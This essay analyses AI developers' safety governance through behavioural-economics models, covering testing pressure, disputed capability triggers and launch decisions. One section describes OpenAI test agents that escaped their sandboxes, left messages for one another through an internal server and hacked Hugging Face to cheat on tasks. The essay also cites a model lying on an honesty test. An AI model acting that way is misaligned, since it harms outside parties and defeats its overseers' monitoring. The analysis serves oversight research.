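Economists who looked for myopia in ordinary companies found it among senior executives. In 2005, John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal published a survey of 401 finance executives and interviews with 20 more. Eighty percent of those surveyed said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target. Fifty-five percent said they would delay a new project to meet one, even if the delay slightly reduced the company's value. Seventy-eight percent would give up some value to make earnings smoother from one period to the next.

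People do not always do what they say in surveys, so evidence on actual spending is useful. In *Equity Vesting and Investment* (2017), Alex Edmans, Vivian Fang and Katharina Lewellen studied the quarters in which chief executives' shares vest, meaning that the executives become free to sell them. Companies typically set those dates years in advance, so current business conditions are unlikely to explain them. When more of a chief executive's shares were vesting, the company's investment in research and equipment grew more slowly.

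These results can be explained without a planner and a doer. The surveyed executives knew that they would be giving up value, and said they would do so because missing targets brings a harsh reaction from the stock market and damages their own reputations. A chief executive who props up this quarter's share price to sell shares has an agency problem with the shareholders who stay. Still, the evidence goes against the idea that farsighted leaders restrain shortsighted staff.

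Shareholder pressure may become more relevant to AI developers as they list their shares. In 2015, John Asker, Joan Farre-Mensa and Alexander Ljungqvist found that listed US companies invested substantially less than similar private ones, especially in industries where share prices react strongly to earnings news. As with investment, a company pays for safety work now and benefits later, so shareholder pressure could reduce safety work too.

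It is hard to call AI developers myopic, though, because they spend enormous sums on models and data centers in the hope of profits years away. A doer who cared only about the present would never do that. If their leaders neglect the future, they do so selectively, counting distant profits more fully than distant harms. Agency theory has a simple explanation, which is that the company keeps the profits while other people suffer much of the harm. A planner-doer account would need to explain why the doer discounts distant harms more than distant profits.

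### What a company can do that a person cannot

In Thaler and Shefrin's model, each doer acts alone and exists for only one period, but a company's teams work at the same time and remember past launches. A safety team can give way on one launch in return for more testing time on the next. A product team that lost an argument in March may be less helpful in June. Bénabou and Pycia's model, in which planner and doer both spend resources to get their way, is closer to office politics than the original, but it can't represent a trade between one launch and the next.

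Employees also have careers and shares. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the dangers of AI. He had been there for four months, and none of his shares would vest until he had been there for six. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said in an interview reported in Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). He still had shares in OpenAI, a previous employer. Safety researchers who stay usually share in the gains from a launch, so even the people closest to the planner's role have some of the doer's incentives.

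Information is another difference. The people who build an AI model can keep quiet about what they know, which is the problem that Brocas and Carrillo's version of the planner-doer model addresses. Anthropic tries to limit this problem by letting many employees read its Risk Reports. Until July 2026, it promised the full text to all staff with ordinary clearance. It now promises the full text to at least 200 people and a lightly redacted version to the rest, because some of the material is very sensitive and the company is growing. The change makes leaks less likely, but fewer colleagues can now spot a missing fact.

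Anthropic staff who spot a problem can report it anonymously, and they can choose a recipient other than the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the report concerns that officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic has also added a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation. Meta promises to protect people who report in good faith, but under a procedure it is still developing, every report ultimately goes to the internal governance staff, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. The last two approve releases, so an employee who thinks a release broke the rules would be complaining partly to the people responsible for it.

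Finally, employees can resign, unlike the planner in a person's head. If the most worried employees leave, those who remain will on average be more willing to launch, which weakens the company's planner. The threat of leaving can also give staff influence, because a public resignation embarrasses the company. Coxon's announcement drew more than 115 million views.

### How a policy got busy teams to act

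The best evidence for the comparison with a planner comes from Anthropic's work against jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving help it should refuse. Anthropic's older policy required strong protection against jailbreaks that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. The employee who led the 2026 rewrite of that policy says the older version led the company to stronger protection than it would otherwise have reached.

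The policy gave researchers a reason to develop better filters, but much of its effect was on coordination. Engineers had to build the filters into the company's products and keep them fast and cheap. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters had blocked and decide who deserved an exemption. Partners that offered Anthropic's models on their own platforms had to run the same filters. These jobs fell to teams with different managers and priorities, and not everyone agreed about the danger. The policy gave them a common goal, and the Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with many departments to keep the work on track.

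The account is more credible because it comes from an employee who argued for loosening the old policy and so had little reason to exaggerate its benefits. The employee may still want the company to look good, however. The same employee was unsure whether this protection deserved all the effort it received.

The teams behaved rather like doers. They were busy with immediate work and did not reliably do something the company wanted in the long run until a rule made it a priority. Anthropic gives a similar reason for its newer practice of publishing safety goals, which it calls a forcing function for work that "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". But Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory fits the story equally well. A farsighted manager whose targets do not include jailbreaks will also put off work on them, and adding them to the targets will help. To tell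 the two explanations apart, we would need to know whether the managers thought they were neglecting the problem by their own standards.

The policy also had a drawback of the kind Holmstrom and Milgrom describe. When a planner can specify only part of a job, the doer may put too much effort into that part. Anthropic's security staff concentrated on a few prominent measures that make it harder to steal a model's weights, especially limits on how quickly data can leave the company's systems. The employee who praised the jailbreak work worries that this led the company to neglect routine security improvements.

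### Staff who worry more than their leaders

Reports from 2026 suggest that many of the people calling for restraint are below top leadership. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported that an OpenAI researcher left over ethical concerns in February, the same week an Anthropic researcher announced their departure. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026), Coxon resigned in September, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly, and called on other employees to rethink their work. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary.

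Mills (2026) gave the broadest account in November, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, which drew on more than two dozen sources. Many employees at the two companies no longer believed that their most powerful internal models could be released safely, and the companies had found some of those models hard to control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold models back, and pointed out that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe.

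In these reports, the employees asking for restraint are the planners, and the executives who approve the rules are the doers they want to restrain, which is the opposite of what one might guess. Product staff don't always favor launching, either. Jeremy Hadfield, a research product manager at Anthropic, wrote in support of a petition called Pacing the Frontier that the speed of AI development "puts pressure on labs to cut corners on safety".

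This evidence is limited because journalists hear more from unhappy employees than from contented ones, and two dozen sources are a small part of two large workforces. Someone can also fear what AI will become without thinking that a company has overridden a safety trigger. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent, but he considered current models low-risk.

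It is also unclear whether leaders worry less. A researcher told Fortune (2026) that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". In a statement quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon similarly claimed that many executives and senior researchers sound measured in the press but admit in private that they are afraid.

If that is true, the conflict may be as much within the executives as between them and their staff. An executive who sincerely fears the next model and approves it anyway looks much like Thaler with the cashews. But Thaler was glad when the bowl was gone, whereas an executive may still think launching is the right decision. The researcher in Fortune's report said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and the fear that less responsible competitors would take the lead. An executive with that fear could approve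 the launch while thinking about the long term.

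## How launch pressure affects the tests that decide whether a trigger is reached

Launch pressure can influence whether a trigger is reached, because it can affect what staff decide to test and how hard they look. A trigger applies only once someone declares that a model has reached the threshold. If the testers find nothing, an executive can launch without breaking the rule, and may never have to approve a model that everyone agrees is dangerous.

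At OpenAI, high scores on the automated tests can lead to a slower investigation by experts, but when scores are low, the Safety Advisory Group may recommend no further investigation. A wrongly high score will therefore probably be checked again, but a wrongly low one may not be. The group also decides, in unclear cases, whether the framework covers a model.

### Less time to look

Testers try to find out the most a model can do in the hands of a determined user, a process researchers call elicitation. They write better prompts, give the model tools and let it run for longer. When they rush this work, they can easily miss an ability the model has, but they rarely credit it with one it lacks, unless it has memorized the answers.

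Suppose a model can break into a certain network in 5 percent of its attempts. A team with time for 4 attempts has about a 19 percent chance of seeing it succeed at least once. With 16 attempts, the number OpenAI used for each of its simulated networks in early 2026, the chance is 56 percent, and with 60 it is 95 percent.

The length of each attempt matters too. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex before its release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the center saw the model still producing new findings after tens of hours of work, which a test that stopped after an afternoon would have missed.

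The best-known complaints about rushed testing concern OpenAI. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that safety staff had about a week to test GPT-4o for catastrophic risks because leadership had already set a May launch date. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

The Financial Times published a similar story in April 2025, citing eight people familiar with the matter (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). Testers had six months with GPT-4 but only days with the newer o3, and sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Four days after the story appeared, OpenAI published a new version of its framework, in which it explained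 that it was releasing models more often and needed automated tests that could keep up.

The claim that schedules got shorter is well supported, since several people described the change and OpenAI defended its pace without denying it. The claim that the work became less thorough rests on the same anonymous sources, and OpenAI disputes it. Nothing public shows that a longer test would have put either model over a threshold. Automated tests are faster, so comparing six months with a few days exaggerates how much scrutiny was lost. But these tests measure only stand-ins for a dangerous ability, and a tight schedule leaves less time for the slower investigations meant to check their results.

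### Which tests count, and what the words mean

In early 2026, OpenAI used three tests to judge whether a model had reached the High level in cybersecurity: hacking puzzles, real flaws in web applications, and attacks on simulated networks. A model had to pass all three before OpenAI would consider it High. OpenAI had ruled out GPT-5.2-Codex because its performance was not consistent enough. On the web-application test, which measures consistency, that model scored 87 percent. GPT-5.3-Codex passed with 90 percent. (The gap on the simulated networks was much wider, at 53 percent against 80.)

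Requiring a model to pass all three tests before the trigger is reached is defensible, because each test has gaps and a good score on one can be misleading. But it also makes the trigger harder to reach. If a dangerous model has an 80 percent chance of passing each test, and the results are independent, it will pass all three and reach the trigger only about half the time.

Thresholds stated in words leave more room for judgment. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared the frameworks in force in late 2025 and found that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI clearly linked its thresholds to particular tests or scores. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) still recommended measurable thresholds to both companies. But it also ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment and praised Anthropic's elicitation, so a company can test well and still be vague about what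 a result would require it to do.

That vagueness was central to a dispute in July 2026. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, several safety experts told Nolan (2026) that at least one of the models appeared to have reached the Critical level. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, agreed on a plain reading of OpenAI's definition. But he pointed out that the definition requires exploits "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the models had used the most severe kind, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system.

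OpenAI did not answer the question directly, but said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report. In August it wrote that it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High. In September it called GPT-6 Astra, which had played no part in the break-in, the first model it had designated Critical. That implies it had not designated the unreleased model Critical either.

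An exact number doesn't necessarily prevent this kind of argument. In August 2025 xAI required its models to lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9 percent of the time, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, objects that a model that takes actions on a computer may be harder to control than a chatbot.

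If xAI's limit had no exception for coding models, the company's reply looks like a reinterpretation of the limit to fit the release. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 percent, just inside the limit. One score isn't enough to tell whether the model was more honest or xAI trained it until it passed.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. It had no definite evidence that the model had reached the High threshold but could not rule it out, so it declared the trigger reached as a precaution. The dispute is about which safeguards should have followed.

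For a model at the High level in cybersecurity, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misuse before outside release and safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use inside the company. The misalignment safeguards protect against a model that acts against its developer's wishes, for instance by sabotaging research. OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring of internal use was too slow to prevent harm and would not have been adequate for a formal report on the misalignment safeguards.

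OpenAI said that the requirement did not apply because it was meant to cover only models that also have long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long operation such as a cyberattack without human direction. OpenAI wrote in the safety report for the launch that it had "recently realized" its wording was ambiguous and would clarify it in a future version.

The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, which a new California law required it to follow or face a fine. OpenAI told Nolan (2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*) that it was confident it had complied and that the model had gone through its full testing and governance process. The state attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

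Both sides can cite the text. The line setting out the requirement doesn't mention autonomy. The phrase OpenAI relies on, "in conjunction with", appears in the neighboring column, where the company describes the risk. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI already lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a possible response to long-range autonomy in any High model, so the cybersecurity requirement would add little if it also depended on autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous, and Gallagher reports that the commentators Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz reached the same conclusion.

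However, OpenAI did not simply invent its reading. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the online commentary on the 2025 text, had said that a High rating in cybersecurity "probably" triggers misalignment safeguards. At least one careful reader therefore had some doubt about the requirement ten months before OpenAI had a launch that depended on it.

Even on OpenAI's reading, GPT-5.3-Codex had to lack long-range autonomy, and the company had no robust way to measure that. It relied on expert judgment and on substitutes such as TerminalBench, which tests how well a model works at a computer's command line. The evidence in its safety report was mixed. OpenAI thought the model's performance on simulated networks suggested improved autonomy over long tasks, and the government's testers had seen it make progress for tens of hours. But the model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios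 in one of Irregular's tests, and on other challenges it sometimes gave up or asked for hints despite instructions not to.

OpenAI's own documents therefore establish that it launched without safeguards it could have defended in a formal report. It relied on a clarification it published with the launch, and that clarification depended on an ability OpenAI could not reliably test for. The critics also allege that the rule plainly forbade this. The text supports their reading, though not overwhelmingly, and the timing makes OpenAI's explanation harder to accept. The clarification looks like a reinterpretation prompted by the launch, but nobody outside OpenAI can know how it would have read the clause without a launch pending.

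The argument about autonomy became harder to make in July, when the models that broke into Hugging Face reportedly worked on their own for days. Johnston asked Nolan where the safeguards were now.

### Whether an upgraded model counts as new

A developer can also avoid a fresh test by deciding that an upgraded model is still the old one. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes Deep Think as an optional setting that improves the model's problem solving while it works on an answer. On February 12, 2026, Google released an upgraded Deep Think that scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles. Gallagher compares this with 31.1 percent for the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro. The earlier preview of Deep Think, which scored 45.1 percent according to *Gemini 3 Pro is a vast intelligence with no spine*, is a fairer comparison, but the improvement is large either way.

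Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". With the upgrade, Google published its *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation*, which covers reasoning, mathematics, code and science. The only report on dangerous capabilities available to outsiders was the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), from the previous November.

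When The Midas Project asked Google about this, a spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When asked again, Google added that it had run further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. Google corrected its first statement but still held that the improvement did not technically trigger the framework's requirements, according to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*.

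A week after the upgrade, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher suspects from the timing of the two releases that the upgraded Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along, which would make Google's first answer wrong.

Even if Google was right that the underlying model had not changed, the old tests may not have been enough, because a model can show new abilities when it uses more computation on a problem. The Deep Think preview scored 45.1 percent on the puzzles, up from 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, but spent about 100 times as much. OpenAI's framework addresses this more explicitly, since it covers significant changes to how the company deploys an existing model, as well as small updates that bring unexpectedly large gains.

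Google had been more cautious with the first version of Deep Think, which it held back for safety testing in November 2025 after releasing Gemini 3 Pro, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. Puzzle scores are also weak evidence of whether a model can help build a weapon. If Google's account of its extra tests is accurate, its main failing was that it did not publish them, so outsiders could not check whether they covered the right dangers.

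### Why a harsher consequence can make a finding less likely

Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who led the 2026 rewrite of its policy, has described this pressure. The old policy had two thresholds that Anthropic had not yet reached, one for chemical and biological weapons and one for automated AI research. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build the required protections in time, so reaching either threshold could have meant a pause of years. Gallagher quotes him as saying he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the company's models lacked the relevant abilities. But he did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable call as a result.

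The admission is more credible because it is uncomfortable for Anthropic, but it also supported a change that Karnofsky had been seeking for a year. His reassurance is weaker evidence than his account of the pressure, because he was judging his own company's decisions, and people do not always notice when a motive has influenced them.

In the invented launch example, launching a dangerous model without safeguards loses 200 on average. Suppose the tests are inconclusive and leadership has to decide whether to declare the threshold reached. Declaring it reached removes the risk but brings a fixed loss, so it is worthwhile if the probability that the model is dangerous, multiplied by 200, exceeds that fixed loss. A doer who counts only a tenth of the later loss from a dangerous launch multiplies by 20 instead, so the probability must be ten times as high before the doer finds the declaration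 worthwhile.

| What follows from declaring the threshold reached | Cost | Planner declares if the probability of danger is above | Doer declares if it is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra monitoring | 6 | 3% | 30% |
| Delayed launch | 30 | 15% | Never |
| Long halt | 150 | 75% | Never |

The planner in the table is perfectly farsighted and still requires 25 times as much evidence for a long halt as for extra monitoring. That is a sensible way to decide what to do, but a capability finding is supposed to state a fact about the model, and readers of a safety report will take it as one. If the consequences of a finding influence it, "not reached" may mean only that the evidence was not strong enough to justify a halt.

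A stricter rule can therefore protect people less. Suppose a halt removes all the danger, but leadership declares the threshold reached in only 3 of 10 cases where the model is dangerous. The rule then removes 30 percent of the danger overall. A weaker rule that requires safeguards removes 48 percent if the safeguards remove 60 percent of the danger and come into force in 8 of 10 cases.

Anthropic's record fits this reasoning. In May 2025 it applied its stronger protections against chemical and biological misuse because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Nine months later, according to Karnofsky, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic thus adopted demanding protections on weak evidence when they were achievable. Karnofsky described the pressure as strongest at thresholds where the required protections were not achievable.

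GPT-6 Astra is a less clear case, since OpenAI acknowledged in August 2026 that the model might have reached a threshold that called for a halt. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI later wrote that its stricter security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. So a developer can declare that a trigger has been reached even when this disrupts its work. But OpenAI interpreted the rule as allowing any work that met the new standards, which made the declaration much less disruptive than a full halt. It also restarted a large training run on August 28, four days before it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model was Critical. A rule that stopped all work for a year would have tested OpenAI's candor more severely.

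### When leaders may not want to know

In Thaler and Shefrin's original model, the planner has all the facts and lacks only willpower, so it does not describe rushed testing, where facts are missing. Brocas and Carrillo's version comes closer because the doer has information that the planner needs, but it assumes that the doer already knows the truth. Nobody knows whether a new AI model has reached a trigger until someone tests it, so people in a hurry to launch can prevent that discovery by leaving too little time for testing, without having to conceal anything.

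Whether the model applies depends on who is rushing the tests. If product staff cut testing short while leaders asked for more, the leaders would be planners without enough information, and Brocas and Carrillo's version would apply. In the reports about GPT-4o, however, leadership set the date and safety staff complained. Neither version of the model covers leaders who prefer not to know about a risk because the finding would oblige them to wait, since both versions assume that the planner wants the truth. A simpler explanation is that whoever orders a test faces a delay if the result is unwelcome, and can avoid that delay by leaving the risk unmeasured.

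OpenAI's reading of its rule for GPT-5.3-Codex created an incentive of this kind. On that reading, the misalignment safeguards became compulsory only if a High model also had long-range autonomy, so a better test for that ability could give the company new obligations. OpenAI had listed long-range autonomy as a research subject in April 2025 and still had no robust test for it ten months later. The ability is hard to measure, and OpenAI said it was working on the problem.

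OpenAI could have set aside Astra's suspicious perfect score, but it built a second test and had its experts investigate further. That work produced much of the evidence for the Critical rating. OpenAI did it within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in, when critics were already asking publicly whether the company had crossed the Critical threshold, and it would have been hard to defend not knowing the answer.

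## Release decisions under pressure: launches that went ahead and launches that were held back

Thin testing can leave a company unaware of a risk, but sometimes a company decides whether to launch a model after a colleague or a test result has already raised doubts about it. Outsiders know a fair amount about five such decisions. A capability trigger applied in only two of them, the releases of Claude Opus 4 and GPT-6 Astra, and both developers added safeguards before release.

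| Decision | Who wanted to go ahead | Who had doubts | Who decided | Did a capability trigger apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing test in India, 2022 | Microsoft | OpenAI | Microsoft | No, none existed yet |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | OpenAI | Some expert testers | OpenAI | No |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic | Nobody in public | Anthropic's leadership | Yes, as a precaution |
| GPT-6 Astra, August to September 2026 | Chief executive Sam Altman | Nobody in public | OpenAI's leadership | Yes |
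| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI, which had planned an October launch | Researchers | OpenAI | OpenAI named none |

### A test that skipped the safety board

In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India without clearance from the joint safety board that it and OpenAI had set up to review AI systems before release. OpenAI had advised against the test, according to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, a summary of an April 2026 New Yorker investigation. Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI director, learned of the test informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, said the incident had been "kind of completely ignored".

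The planner-doer model doesn't fit this case well because the party that wanted to launch and the party that objected were separate companies. OpenAI could advise Microsoft but apparently could not stop it, which is closer to an agency problem between partners. Microsoft skipped an approval procedure, and nobody seems to have penalized it. It did not breach a capability trigger, since Anthropic published the first safety framework almost a year later.

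### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and rash decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later and explained the mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another part of the training that had kept flattery in check. The automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no launch test for flattery, so it had to weigh the good results against a few testers' impressions. It gave the results more weight and released the update.

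No capability trigger applied here either, since flattery falls outside the three areas that OpenAI's framework covers.

OpenAI's response resembles the planner's regret. It called the launch the wrong decision and promised to treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the metrics are good. But a myopic doer neglects later costs, and these appeared within three days, so OpenAI seems to have misjudged an immediate effect. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory explains the mistake better, since user approval was easy to measure and the testers' unease was not.

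The strongest allegations that a developer breached a trigger concern OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1. Neither breach has been confirmed. Each company says its rule did not apply, and a developer that interprets its own rules can usually make that argument.

### Claude Opus 4 and safeguards that were ready in time

Anthropic's policy in 2025 required a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 that May, Anthropic ran a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Those who used the model scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic had ruled out this level of capability in every earlier model but could not rule it out in Opus 4, so it applied the protections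 as a precaution.

Anthropic announced the protections on May 22, the day it released the model. They included filters against jailbreaks and limits on outgoing data. About a week earlier, the company had narrowed the security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, which made compliance somewhat easier.

Anthropic followed its trigger, but doing so did not take much willpower. Staff had built the filters in advance, so the company could follow its rule and still launch. The filters used extra computing power and blocked some harmless requests by mistake. Anthropic prepared its safeguards before it had a finished model to sell, like the saver in Fudenberg and Levine's example, who decides how much cash to carry before reaching the shops.

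### How OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face

During the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI staff repeatedly had to decide whether to stop work after a warning, though they were not deciding on a launch. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that require a model to find and exploit software flaws. The models worked as agents, taking actions on a computer by themselves. Each agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet connection, but could install software from an internal server called Artifactory.

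OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the break-in at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, to a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The agents' tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Many agents looked for ways to cheat on these rather than give up. They used Artifactory to reach the internet and to leave messages for one another, then attacked Hugging Face in search of answers. Some agents refused to take part, and one reasoned that the attack was "clearly unethical".

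The warnings had started two months earlier:

- **May 12:** During a training run, an agent left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file.
- **Late May:** An OpenAI team noticed an agent using the message board and found agents on the internet without permission.
- **June 27:** A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents moving through the network with the help of the message board. On-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported.
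- **July 4 to 8:** The agents' heavy activity crashed Artifactory. Security staff removed exposed passwords and keys, rebuilt the server and let the evaluations resume. By July 8, the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet.
- **July 11:** Agents began running their own code on Hugging Face's servers. They eventually reached 41 of them.
- **July 19:** Another alert led OpenAI to start shutting down the evaluation.

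OpenAI learned of the break-in about a week after it happened, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). On July 20, OpenAI's investigators linked the company's models to an attack that Hugging Face had already disclosed.

### Why nobody was watching

OpenAI had automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. The company ran them on many of its largest training runs and on most internal use of coding agents, which it considered the riskiest work, but not on these evaluations. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI later found that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in.

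The company had also switched off other safeguards it uses for customers, because it wanted to learn the models' full abilities. That is a good reason to remove a filter that makes a model refuse, but a weaker reason to go without a monitor, which can watch for an escape without making the model worse at its task.

Cost may have been a factor. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing it covers. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that experts put the computing cost of investigating the incident at between $4 million and $15 million. At OpenAI's estimated rate, that money would have paid to monitor $20 million to $75 million worth of computing. Counting the harm to Hugging Face and the delays to OpenAI's own research would strengthen the case for monitoring.

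Staff would have been myopic if they had foreseen an escape but given it too little weight because it lay in the future. Pachocki says they did not foresee it. That is plausible for May, when the agents' abilities surprised people, but less convincing for June 27, when staff knew that agents were moving through the network and let the evaluation continue.

It is unclear whether a written trigger applied. The rule at issue in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex requires misalignment safeguards before large-scale internal use. It may also have covered GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved. OpenAI could argue that an evaluation is not large-scale internal use. Critics could reply that the rule was meant to cover hundreds of agents working for days.

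### Getting used to warning signs

People can also ignore a warning because they have seen similar ones before and nothing terrible happened. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed this explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff in January 1986, killing all seven people on board.

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. From 1981 on, engineers sometimes found after a flight that hot gas had damaged the rings. They studied the damage and accepted it because they concluded that the joint still had a margin of safety. Worse damage on a later flight looked like a small departure from what they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance.

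Suppose a team investigates a problem only if it is at least 20 percent worse than the last one it accepted. If each new problem is 15 percent worse than the one before, the team never investigates, and after five steps it is accepting a problem twice as serious as the original.

In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described how organizations drift toward the limit of safe operation as managers push for lower costs and workers look for easier ways to do their jobs. Each adjustment makes sense to the person who makes it, but nobody can see the limit clearly, and eventually someone crosses it.

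On the evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting because the forecast was far colder than for any earlier launch. NASA officials challenged the recommendation. Four senior Thiokol managers then discussed it among themselves and overruled their engineers. This reverses the roles in Thaler and Shefrin's comparison with a firm, since the workers asked for restraint and the bosses wanted to go ahead. Journalists have reported a similar pattern at OpenAI and Anthropic.

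The roles were less clear-cut than this, because some of the engineers who objected had earlier helped classify the O-ring damage as acceptable. In Vaughan's account, the managers followed NASA's procedures and believed the risk was acceptable. She rejected the popular view that they had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives to keep to the schedule.

This differs from the planner-doer model. Thaler knew he should stop eating the cashews even as he ate them. Someone who has grown used to a warning sign feels no such conflict, because their idea of what is safe has changed. A fixed standard might help them where more willpower would not, since they could compare today's problem with the original limit as well as with last month's problem.

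Parts of the Hugging Face story fit Vaughan's explanation. OpenAI staff saw agents break the rules in May, let the evaluation run after the alert in June, and restarted it in July after fixing the faults they knew about. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, counted at least three escapes by OpenAI's test agents in three weeks.

But people can only get used to a warning that reaches them. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although another team had seen it in May. Vaughan's term for this is structural secrecy, meaning that the way an organization divides its work keeps people from seeing the whole problem. Structural secrecy describes July better than the normalization of deviance does. The June decision is the best candidate for normalization, but nobody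 has published the on-call staff's reasons.

There is little evidence that schedule pressure influenced the decision to resume testing. OpenAI was due to launch its GPT-5.6 models on July 9, the day after the agents regained internet access, so its staff may have been busy, but none of the published accounts connects the launch to the decision. Two months is also a short time for standards to drift compared with the four years NASA spent flying with damaged O-rings.

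### The pause on Astra

OpenAI reacted to the break-in much more strongly than it had to the earlier warnings. It stopped its most advanced models from running code in its research systems until it had secured each kind of work. It also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release. In this stage of training, a model practices tasks and earns rewards.

OpenAI's framework applied directly once the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. On August 7, OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of the model with software tools. Axios reported that this may have been the first time a leading developer committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks.

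The effect of the trigger is hard to separate from the effect of the break-in. In August, OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Forlini. But in September it wrote that the two-week halt followed the Hugging Face incident and was meant to secure its training systems. The August 7 pause is the clearest effect of the trigger itself, but OpenAI might have read its rule less strictly without the break-in.

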